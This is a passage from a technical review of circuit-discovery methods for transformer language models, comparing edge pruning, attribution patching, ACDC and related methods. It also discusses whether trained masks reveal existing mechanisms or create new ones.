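| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
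| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

These divergences are easier to judge when converted to probabilities. If the full model were certain of one name, a circuit that gave that name probability $q$ would have a divergence of $-\log q$. A circuit that gave each of the two names a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69. A score of 0.25 would mean a probability of 78 per cent for the model's answer, 0.92 would mean 40 per cent, and 3.47 would mean only 3 per cent. GPT-2 small is not certain of its answer, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

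EAP is by far the fastest method with a few hundred prompts, but its running time grows with the number of prompts. Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so its running time hardly changes. EAP's divergence also rises slightly with more prompts, which suggests that the error comes from the approximation rather than too little data.

Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs. One program computes the proportion of x's so far in a sequence, and the other reverses a list. But ACDC had already recovered both circuits with the same kind of ablation, so this test doesn't show which method is better.

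Bhaskar and colleagues left other mask-training methods out of their comparison because Conmy and colleagues had found them worse than ACDC. Those methods mask nodes or heads, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Edge Pruning's advantage comes from training a mask and how much comes from masking edges.

### A circuit in a model with 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one circuit on prompts with a written instruction and another on prompts with three worked examples, then tested both circuits on both kinds of prompt.

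| Part of the model kept | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 is very large. The shared edges alone are much more accurate than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model relies on largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. However, each circuit loses accuracy on the kind of prompt it wasn't trained on, so the shared edges don't fully explain the model's behaviour.

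Accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit's accuracy is only 2.75 percentage points below the full model's, but the circuit gives the same answer as the model on only 90 per cent of prompts. If every answer is either True or False, the circuit must be wrong on about 6.4 per cent of prompts that the model gets right, and right on about 3.6 per cent that the model gets wrong. The second group raises the circuit's accuracy, even though the circuit fails to reproduce the model's answer in both.

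The search used 32 GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues note that even a circuit this sparse is hard to interpret because it still has hundreds of edges.

### Pruning weights and edges together

In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) train masks for a model's weights and edges at the same time. They call the resulting set of weights and edges a sheaf, and their method DiscoGP. The method uses zero ablation because they think a circuit is worth finding only if it can work without values supplied by the rest of the model.

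DiscoGP also trains the complement, which is everything outside the circuit, to fail. The loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The fidelity term is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the full model's answer, and the sparsity term penalises the share of weights and edges kept. The completeness term is

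$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \tilde p(y_k),$$

where $\tilde p(y_k)$ is the probability that the complement gives to the $k$th of $K$ possible answers. It is lowest when the complement gives them all equal probability. With two answers, the minimum is 0.69, while a complement that gives one answer 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent scores 1.20.

This term favours keeping both components of an OR pair in the circuit, so that the complement fails to produce the behaviour. A size penalty alone favours keeping only one, which leaves the other in the complement and lets the complement produce the behaviour.

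Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP with ACDC, EAP, Edge Pruning and a version of DiscoGP that masks only weights. The table covers the indirect object task, except for the last column, which gives average accuracy on factual questions.

| Method | Edges kept | Weights kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of the complement | Accuracy on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.5% | 100% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 1.0% |
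| EAP | 3.5% | 100% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 0.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 49.9% | 90.4% |
| weights only | 100% | 1.9% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 91.8% |
| DiscoGP | 2.0% | 1.8% | 100% | 49.2% | 93.1% |

DiscoGP gives the smallest circuits and matches or exceeds every other method's accuracy. But Edge Pruning also leaves a complement that does no better than guessing between the two names, even though it has no completeness term in its original form. These figures therefore don't show how much the completeness term contributes.

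The ranking of the older methods changes on grammar tasks. In one task, the model has to match a noun to "this" or "these" with an adjective in between. Edge Pruning's circuit kept 7.1 per cent of the edges and was right 50.3 per cent of the time, while ACDC's kept 7.0 per cent and was right 82.4 per cent of the time. DiscoGP's circuit was right 95.5 per cent of the time with 5.7 per cent of the edges and 0.5 per cent of the weights.

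### Replacing activations with noise

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid the need to design altered prompts for the search. They blend each component's activation $h_i$ with random noise $\epsilon_i$:

$$\hat h_i = m_i h_i + (1 - m_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

The noise has the same mean and variance as the component's activations in the current batch of prompts. Training minimises the divergence from the full model plus a penalty on how much information passes through the mask. The circuit is the set of components with the highest mask values, up to a chosen number.

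The noise also prevents layer normalisation from undoing a small mask value. At a mask value of 0.1, the component's signal has only $0.1^2/0.9^2$, or about one eightieth, of the noise's variance, and amplifying the signal would amplify the noise as well.

Bian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. They ablated everything outside each finished circuit by substituting values from altered prompts. On the indirect object task, their circuits had a higher logit difference than those found by ACDC, attribution patching and an older mask-training method when the circuits kept fewer than about 90 of the 144 heads. With more heads, the other methods scored higher. On the task of completing a range of years, ACDC did better when the circuits were small, and the two methods were about equal above 70 heads. They suggest that their method has more difficulty with this task because many years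 are correct.

The edge version beat ACDC and EAP on the two tasks. On the years task, its circuits kept a gap of more than 50 percentage points between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, with a divergence below 0.15, even when few edges remained. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, its circuits also had a higher logit difference than EAP's when they kept 30,000 to 70,000 of the model's 2.2 million edges.

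### Choosing components for their joint effect

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wei and colleagues search for the components that change a score most when overwritten together. Everything outside the selected set keeps running, which reverses the usual question. In one task, they change "she" to "he" in "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she", overwrite the selected components' activations with those from the altered sentence, and measure the change in the ratio of two continuations' probabilities. A score of 0.11 means the ratio rises by 11 per cent.

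The method trains a continuous mask with a size penalty and an $m(1-m)$ penalty on intermediate values. Both penalties grow during training. After each pass through the data, the method rounds the mask at 0.5 and stops if the rounded set is within the size limit.

The table shows results on a similar set of sentences about gender, WinoGender, when each method selects 20 per cent of the heads.

| Method | GPT-2 medium, 384 heads | Time | GPT-2 XL, 1,200 heads | Time |
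|---|---|---|---|---|
| best of 1,000 random sets | 0.153 | 7 min | 0.078 | 25 min |
| top $k$ by single effect | 0.201 | 3 min | 0.175 | 29 min |
| greedy search | 0.224 | 6 hours | not reported | |
| trained mask | 0.218 | 1.6 min | 0.190 | 3.5 min |

The trained mask comes close to greedy search in a small fraction of the time. The "top $k$" method here measures every head's effect with a real intervention, which takes at least one run per head. Yan and colleagues didn't test gradient scores, which would need far fewer runs, so the times don't show that training a mask is faster than attribution patching.

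The mask's advantage over top $k$ is much larger for MLP neurons. On sentences about professions, with 15 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small, the mask scored 8,655 and top $k$ scored 141. Yan and colleagues count the 768 coordinates of each MLP block's output as neurons, so the model has 9,216 neurons rather than the usual 36,864.

They also report that about half of the components raise the score and half lower it, so a search that picks only those that raise it can change the output more than overwriting the whole model would. With 10 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the score reached about 61 billion. A score this large shows how far an intervention can distort the model, but it is little evidence of how biased the model is in ordinary use or whether the selected set is sufficient.

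Top $k$ beat Yan and colleagues' mask in two of the comparisons in their tables, although they write that the mask does better across all models and sizes. When selecting 10 per cent of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B on WinoGender, top $k$ scored 0.450 and the mask 0.366. Top $k$ also did better with 2.5 per cent of the neurons in DistilGPT2. In both cases the mask did better with larger sets.

Searching heads and neurons together gave sets made almost entirely of neurons. Neurons greatly outnumber heads, and overwriting them has a stronger combined effect. Yan and colleagues instead treated each MLP block as one component when they searched LLaMA-13B on the arithmetic task from Davies and colleagues. This search selected eight heads and two MLP blocks, about as many components as Davies and colleagues had found.

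### Attribution patching first, pruning second

Much of Edge Pruning's running time goes to edges that a faster method could rule out. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first use EAP with a low threshold to discard the least promising edges, then run Edge Pruning on the rest. They tested the hybrid on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, keeping about 6 per cent of the edges.

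| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 49 minutes |
| hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 26 minutes |

The hybrid takes 46 per cent less time and gives almost the same result. It also keeps four S-Inhibition Heads, some of which EAP drops when used alone to find a small circuit. These heads affect the answer through the Name Mover Heads, so they can receive low individual scores.

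Pruning can't restore an edge that EAP has already discarded. In a perfect OR pair, both edges score 0 in the intact model, so a strict threshold could remove both before training starts. A low threshold makes this less likely but leaves more work for the slower pruning stage. Gu and colleagues haven't tuned the threshold, and their results come from one task and one model.

### A shared benchmark

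Each of these studies uses its own tasks, sizes and measures. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a common set, with four tasks and five models. It has one track for locating circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

In the circuit track, the benchmark scores a method on circuits of many sizes. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the method's circuit when it keeps a share $k$ of the components, on the scale where the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The two measures are

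$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the full model, so a method may do better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size, while another's have 1.3 over half the range of sizes and 0.7 over the other half. The second method has the better CPR, 1.0 compared with 0.8, but the worse CMD, 0.3 compared with 0.2.

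On this benchmark, attribution methods and trained masks located circuits better than the other approaches. This result is more favourable to attribution than the one Bhaskar and colleagues obtained with EAP.

The benchmark also provided the rules for a community competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Its leaderboard remains open to new methods. In the track for variables, one team made large gains by projecting activations into fewer dimensions and using non-linear projections.

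Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods for their entry in the circuit track. They tried parallel ensembles, which merge each edge's scores from different methods, for example by taking the average, minimum or maximum. They also tried sequential ensembles, which run methods one after another, as the hybrid of EAP and Edge Pruning does.

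When components interact, the result depends on the rule for merging scores from the intact and ablated models. These scores are opposite for the components in the toy OR and AND pairs, so taking the maximum gives all four components a score of 1, while taking the minimum gives them all 0. The maximum finds every component that matters, but it keeps both members of the OR pair when one would be enough.

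### Which gates each method recovers

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* compares the gates recovered by greedy search such as ACDC, gradient scores such as EAP, and trained masks such as Edge Pruning. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. The table applies to searches that start from the intact model and ablate components.

| Method | AND | OR | ADDER | Faithful circuit | Complement fails |
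|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy search | all inputs | some inputs | all inputs | yes | no |
| gradient scores | all inputs | none | all inputs | no | no |
| trained masks | all inputs | some inputs | all inputs | yes | no |

Greedy search and trained masks keep at least one input of each OR gate, which is enough for a faithful circuit. Searches that instead restore components to the ablated model recover all OR inputs but not all AND inputs, so their circuits aren't faithful.

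To check the labels, the study took indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small, removed one or two edges into the same component, and measured the change in divergence. Removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but little damage for OR gates. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did substantially more damage than removing one. The pattern was similar for circuits from ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning.

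The labels depend on circuit size, because they come from comparing a circuit found by ablating with one found by restoring. If the first circuit is much larger, it may contain ADDER edges that the second is too small to include, and the method would mislabel them as AND edges. The study reduces this problem by giving both circuits about the same number of edges.

The table's verdicts describe idealised gates, and real results don't always match them. The row for gradient scores doesn't apply to EAP-IG, which can give OR inputs positive scores. The table also implies that the complement of a trained mask's circuit should still work, but Yu and colleagues found that the complement of Edge Pruning's indirect object circuit did no better than guessing. One possible reason is that a spare OR input depends on other edges that were in the circuit. Zero ablation may also have damaged the complement.

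### Why the studies disagree

Three of these studies ran Edge Pruning on the indirect object task and reported the divergence from the full model.

| Study | Ablation | Edges kept | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | another prompt | 3.4% | 0.92 | 3.47 | 0.25 |
| Yu and colleagues | zero | 2.5–3.5% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gu and colleagues | another prompt | 6% | not tested | not reported | 0.19 |

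Edge Pruning has the lowest divergence in every comparison, but its divergence is about eight times as high in the first study as in the second, with a similar share of edges. The two studies use different ablations and possibly different prompts, so scores from different rows aren't comparable.

Which method does best can also depend on the size of the circuit. Bian and colleagues' method has the highest logit difference when the circuit has few heads but falls behind when it has many, so a test at a single size could favour either side. On a task about matching pronouns to plural nouns, Yu and colleagues found that EAP was right 95.3 per cent of the time with 8.7 per cent of the edges, and Edge Pruning was right 87.9 per cent of the time with 2.8 per cent. Because the circuits differed in size, this result doesn't show which method would do better with the same number of edges.

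Changing the metric can reverse a conclusion even for the same circuits. On another of Yu and colleagues' grammar tasks, ACDC's circuit had a divergence of 0.120 and DiscoGP's had 0.118, so they look equally faithful. But ACDC's circuit was right 50.2 per cent of the time and DiscoGP's 95.1 per cent. When two candidates are nearly tied, a small shift in probability can change the answer. Bian and colleagues' two measures can also disagree, because leaving out heads that make the correct name less likely tends to raise both the logit difference and the divergence.

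The tuning of the baselines is harder to assess. Yan and colleagues report that the method of Davies and colleagues consistently failed to reach the sizes they asked for, because many of its mask entries stayed fractional. Davies and colleagues had reported that rounding their own masks had little effect. Both accounts could be correct, since the binarisation gap depends on the penalty, the score and the length of training. Edge Pruning scored 50.3 per cent on a grammar task, with more than twice the share of edges it needed for a perfect score on indirect objects. Poor settings may also explain this result.

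Most of these comparisons also use plain EAP, although Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG often gives more faithful circuits for about five times the computation. EAP took 21 seconds on 200 prompts, so EAP-IG would take under two minutes, compared with 46 minutes for Edge Pruning. Using EAP-IG as the baseline could therefore narrow the gap that Bhaskar and colleagues found, and it would still be much faster than Edge Pruning.

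## Whether a trained mask finds a mechanism or makes one

A trained mask can keep a small share of a model's parts and still match its behaviour closely. The natural conclusion is that the intact model produces the behaviour with those parts. An objection to this conclusion has three steps:

1. Training a mask is a form of training, because it adjusts parameters by gradient descent to lower a loss on examples.
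2. A mask over enough parts can make a network do something that the intact network doesn't do, or does in another way.
3. Good performance under a mask therefore doesn't show that the intact model uses the parts the mask kept.

Because a mask is trained, it might create a behaviour rather than find an existing mechanism. The clearest evidence on whether it can comes from networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism to find.

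### Masks on random networks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask with one entry per weight. They scaled up the weights the mask kept in each layer to make up for those it removed. On handwritten digits, the masked network scored 97.8 per cent, against 97.7 per cent for the same network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their deepest network scored 76.3 per cent with a mask and 78.3 per cent with trained weights. Guessing would give 10 per cent on either task.

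Their explanation is that masking partly trains the network. Setting a weight to 0 changes its value, and they found that pruning worked well when it removed weights that training was already moving towards 0.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, obtained a similar result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They gave each weight a trainable score and kept the top 30 per cent in each layer. A large random network masked this way classified 73.3 per cent of images correctly, the same as ResNet-34, a smaller trained network. On CIFAR-10, masks did best when they kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible subsets is largest at 50 per cent. Masks also did better on wider networks when the number of weights kept was the same, which suggests that having more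 weights to choose from helps.

Masks can also make transformers with random weights perform a task. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying a different mask to the same random weights for each layer. With pretrained word embeddings, it reached 98 per cent of a small trained transformer's BLEU score on one benchmark. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, trained masks on randomly initialised GPT-2 models, and the loss on Wikipedia text approached that of models with trained weights.

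### Why random networks contain working subnetworks

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that results like these are to be expected in large enough random networks. For any target network with bounded weights and ReLU units, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide almost certainly contains a subnetwork that matches the target's output, to any chosen precision, on every input of bounded size.

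The proof builds each weight of the target from random ones. A path through two random layers can replace a weight of 0.6 if the weights along it multiply to about 0.6, and a wide enough network almost certainly has such a path. Later proofs, including *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (2020), reduced the width required. One technique is to add several random values. Among 0.93, −0.41, 0.22, −0.15 and 0.68, the closest single match to 0.6 is 0.68, but the first four add to 0.59. Each extra value doubles the number of possible sums, so the number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

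Otsuka and colleagues extended the argument to attention. A head compares token positions using the product of two matrices, one for queries and one for keys, so pruning two random matrices can approximate any product the target head uses. Their theorem covers transformers without normalisation layers, but language models have these layers.

These theorems apply to masks on individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole neurons is much less powerful in networks with one hidden layer. Neuron removal can do no more than leaving the hidden neurons at their random weights and training only the output weights, which can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. A weight mask can change what a neuron computes, while a neuron mask can only keep or remove the neuron. A head mask is similarly restricted because it keeps or removes all of a head's weights together.

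### How much a mask can encode

The number of possible masks gives a rough measure of this freedom. Choosing $k$ of $N$ parts conveys

$$B = \log_2 \binom{N}{k}$$

bits of information. A standard result in learning theory uses $B$ to limit overfitting. With 95 per cent confidence, a mask's accuracy on its $n$ training prompts exceeds its accuracy on new prompts from the same source by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

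The table applies both formulas to GPT-2 small. The last column gives the number of training prompts that would guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points.

| Choice | Bits | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 144 heads | 49 | 7,500 |
| 26 of 144 heads | 95 | 14,000 |
| 390 of 32,491 edges | 3,000 | 420,000 |
| 1,000 of 36,864 neurons | 6,600 | 920,000 |
| 1.8% of 85 million weights | 11 million | 1.5 billion |

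A mask over weights therefore has about 200,000 times as much freedom as a choice of ten heads. Masks often generalise from far fewer prompts than the guarantee requires. The count also leaves out anything else training adjusts, such as the stand-in values in optimal ablation.

A low count limits how many arbitrary answers a mask can memorise, but the mask could still create the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose one component writes the right answer to the output and another writes its exact opposite, and the two cancel. Removing the second component takes one bit, and the model then gives the right answer on every prompt, including new ones. The mask hasn't overfitted, but the intact model lacks this behaviour.

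Small masks can adapt real models too. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tried masks with one entry for each of 72 weight matrices in the language model BERT. Those 72 bits and a trained output layer were enough to label parts of speech and parse sentences with high accuracy.

### Training the same mask on a random model

One control is to train the same kind of mask on a model with random weights. If that mask does just as well, the success of the mask on the trained model is no evidence of a learned mechanism.

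Cao and colleagues used this control for subnetwork probing, which trains a mask of hard concrete gates to find out whether a model encodes a linguistic property. The usual alternative is to train a small new network, called a probe, on the model's activations, but the probe might learn the task on its own. The researchers compared neuron masks with a probe on three versions of BERT: the trained model, one with random weights in every layer above the word embeddings, and one with random word embeddings as well.

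| Task and method | Trained BERT | Random layers | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| parts of speech, probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| parsing, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| parsing, probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| names of people and places, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| names of people and places, probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

For parsing, the mask scores 33 points higher on the trained model than on the one with random layers, so it depends heavily on what those layers learned. For parts of speech the difference is only 6 points, probably because a word's embedding often indicates its part of speech. Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are less able than probes to learn a task on their own. Their results clearly support this for names in the fully random model, but masks did slightly better than probes at labelling parts of speech in both random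 models.

The position of the selected weights is further evidence. In the trained model, the masks concentrated on lower layers for parts of speech, higher layers for parsing, and still higher layers for names, the same order that earlier work with probes had found. In the model with random layers, the selected weights were spread evenly across layers.

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, ran a similar test on two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, using DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges. The table shows accuracy on test recordings. The intact models have a trained output layer, while all the masked models have a random one that stays fixed.

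| Task | HuBERT, intact | HuBERT, masked | Random HuBERT, masked | Wav2Vec, intact | Wav2Vec, masked | Random Wav2Vec, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vowels | 79.8% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 55.3% | 85.3% | 74.3% |
| 24 consonants | 78.2% | 85.0% | 57.4% | 48.1% | 81.4% | 57.6% |
| keywords | 97.8% | 93.9% | 79.7% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 78.1% |
| 4 emotions | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 65.3% | 58.5% |

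Masked models with random weights do worse than masked trained models on all four tasks, by 5 to 28 points. Wei and colleagues argue that the two would do equally well if the search only built circuits out of noise, so the masks do use what the trained models learned. But a mask can also produce high accuracy in a model that has learned nothing. It raises a random HuBERT to 77 per cent at recognising 15 vowels, where guessing would give about 7 per cent, and a masked random Wav2Vec recognises vowels better than the intact trained model does. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a mask can adapt a model much as fine-tuning does, which would explain why many of their circuits outperform the full model.

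A mask's score on a random model depends on how the researcher draws the random weights, so a poor score may also understate what a mask can build. Ramanujan and colleagues reached 73.3 per cent on ImageNet with random weights of equal size and random sign, but only 68.0 per cent with normally distributed weights. Even if a mask scores much higher on the trained model, that shows only that training produced something useful for the task. The mask may combine the model's features in a way that the intact model doesn't.

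Other interpretability methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of random networks, and it recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

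### Correct answers or the model's own answers

A mask trained to give correct answers can outperform the model, which is a sign that it has changed the computation. Cao and colleagues trained their masks on correct answers, as did *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). The masks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) are also trained to minimise task error. A mask trained to match the model's own output has to reproduce the model's mistakes too. In the earlier example of two components that cancel, this target would penalise the mask for giving the right answer.

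In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier paper on DiscoGP, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) use the full model's top answer as the target. They argue against matching the whole output distribution because this penalises a circuit for differences unrelated to the task. But the top answer doesn't show how confident the model was, so a circuit can match every answer and still assign different probabilities.

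The model's mistakes are useful evidence only if it makes enough of them. GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on 99.3 per cent of indirect object prompts, so its answer differs from the correct one on about seven prompts in a thousand. CodeLlama-13B, by contrast, gets 18 per cent of the logical expressions wrong. The circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found for prompts with an instruction matches the model's answer 90 per cent of the time, so it reproduces about 80 per cent of the model's mistakes. A circuit with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would reproduce about 21 per cent. Some expressions are probably hard for any method, which would raise the 21 per cent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the circuit shares much of the model's computation.

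A masked network could reproduce the model's mistakes through a different mechanism. Malach and colleagues' theorem allows any target network of the right type, including a trained one with all its mistakes, so a weight mask with enough freedom could imitate a model using random weights. A head mask could also match the model by a different route. On the indirect object task, it might keep the Backup Name Mover Heads and drop the Name Mover Heads, although the backups do much of their copying only when the Name Mover Heads are missing. A researcher can look for such cases by comparing the selected heads' activations in the masked and intact models.

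### New prompts, random sets and unrelated tasks

Testing a circuit on new prompts rules out memorisation. On the 30-template task, specifying Bhaskar and colleagues' 390 edges takes about 3,000 bits, so their mask could in principle have memorised the answers to its 200 training prompts, but the circuit was also faithful on new prompts. Zhou and colleagues, however, saw significant overfitting in their two deepest networks and had to stop training the masks early.

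But a mechanism that the mask created can also generalise. On vowels, the masked random HuBERT was right 76.7 per cent of the time on training recordings and 77.3 per cent on test recordings. Testing on new prompts also doesn't show whether the circuit works on other kinds of sentence, unless the researcher includes some.

Comparing a circuit with random sets of the same size tests whether almost any set would do. Li and Janson's selected circuit passed this test easily, but trained masks on random networks pass it too. Zhou and colleagues found that random masks left their digit classifier at 10 per cent accuracy, while trained masks raised it to 97.8 per cent. The comparison is also uneven, because training searches far more sets than the researcher samples. Taking the best of 1,000 random sets, as Yan and colleagues did, amounts to about 10 bits of selection, whereas choosing 77 of the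 384 heads in GPT-2 medium allows about 273 bits.

Another control is to train a mask of the same size on a task that the model is unlikely to have learned, such as giving each name an arbitrary label. If the mask succeeds, success on the original task is weak evidence that the model already had a mechanism for it. Researchers have used such random tasks to check probes, but published results for circuits are hard to find.

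The closest evidence, which comes from weight masks, supports the objection that training a mask can create a mechanism. Cao and colleagues cite work in which an image classifier learned new tasks through a mask over its weights, and two later studies that used weight pruning as an alternative to fine-tuning language models. It is less clear whether a mask over 144 heads could do the same. If such a mask could not make the model perform an unrelated task no harder than the original one, that would count against the objection for head masks.

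## What a selected set says about how the model works

Suppose a mask over attention heads passes every control against overfitting and invention. The researcher then has a list of heads that the model probably uses, but no account of what they do. There are four claims a researcher might make about such a list, from weakest to strongest:

- *Sufficiency*: the selected components reproduce the behaviour when a stated ablation removes everything else.
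- *Reliance*: the intact model produces the behaviour through these components.
- *Role*: each component does a stated job, such as copying a name.
- *Algorithm*: together, these jobs make up a stated procedure that leads to the answer.

Mask training measures sufficiency directly, because its loss is the mismatch that remains after ablating everything outside the set. To show that the model relies on the set, a researcher also has to check that ablating the set in the intact model breaks the behaviour, and that further ablations affect the circuit and the full model in the same way. A mask can't establish a head's role, because its entry for that head shows only whether the head stays. The researcher has to find out what the head reads and writes, then test the proposed role on inputs where a different role would give a different result. Supporting a claim about the algorithm also requires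 changing the intermediate results and checking that the answer changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

Different algorithms can give the same answers to the same prompts. In "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", a model could answer with the name that occurs only once or with the name mentioned first. The two rules agree whenever the correct name comes first. Wang and colleagues used both name orders, so choosing the name mentioned first can't explain their results.

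### The heads in the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by path patching instead of training a mask. Path patching replaces one head's output with the output it produces on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along direct routes to a chosen destination. The researcher keeps the other heads' original outputs while computing what reaches that destination. The destination can be the model's output or one of another head's three inputs, which are its queries, keys and values. The values determine what the head copies.

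| Class | Heads | Evidence that selected them | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | direct effect on the output | copy the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | direct effect on the output, in the opposite direction | make that name less likely |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | effect on the Name Movers' queries | turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | effect on the S-Inhibition Heads' values or keys | signal where the repeated name first occurred |
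| Induction | 4 | effect on the S-Inhibition Heads' values or keys | supply the same signal by another route |
| Previous Token | 2 | effect on the Induction Heads' keys | mark each token with the one before it |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | direct effect on the output once the Name Movers are gone | copy a name when the Name Movers can't |

A head mask could at best recover the list of 26 heads. An edge mask could also recover some of the connections in the third column. The roles in the last column come from attention patterns and further experiments.

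### Sufficiency depends on the test

The circuit's score of 87 per cent was measured by mean-ablating whole heads, with a separate choice of heads at each token position. Miller and colleagues varied that procedure. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of with means, lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Scores were also lower when the test did not distinguish between token positions. With edge ablation at specific positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent, although this version matches the proposed circuit best.

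The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2/2.5$, or 80 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

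Scores for single prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Some of this variation comes from the measure, since a percentage becomes huge when the full model's logit difference is close to 0. But Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual prompts.

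The choice of ablation also partly determines which circuit is correct. One of the compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC has an edge that carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under ablation with another prompt, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues found circuits using other-prompt ablation but compared them with the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit for the matching ablation as the standard, ACDC, a trained mask and a gradient method all recovered it perfectly, so ACDC's earlier poor result on these models came from the mismatch between ablations.

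In another case, the ablation introduced a wrong answer. The language model Pythia-2.8B can name the sport that a famous athlete plays. When the replacement values came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, they brought in that athlete's sport, and a published circuit for this task was right 0 per cent of the time. Guessing among the three sports would be right 33 per cent of the time. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

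### Other prompts and other tasks

A sufficiency claim covers only the prompts tested. Even within Wang and colleagues' templates, the circuit scored higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first than on those where the other name does. The claim also covers only the choice between the two names, and GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49 per cent. Results on other models suggest caution about wider claims. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits lost accuracy when the prompt format changed, and Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could make a circuit in an image network unfaithful.

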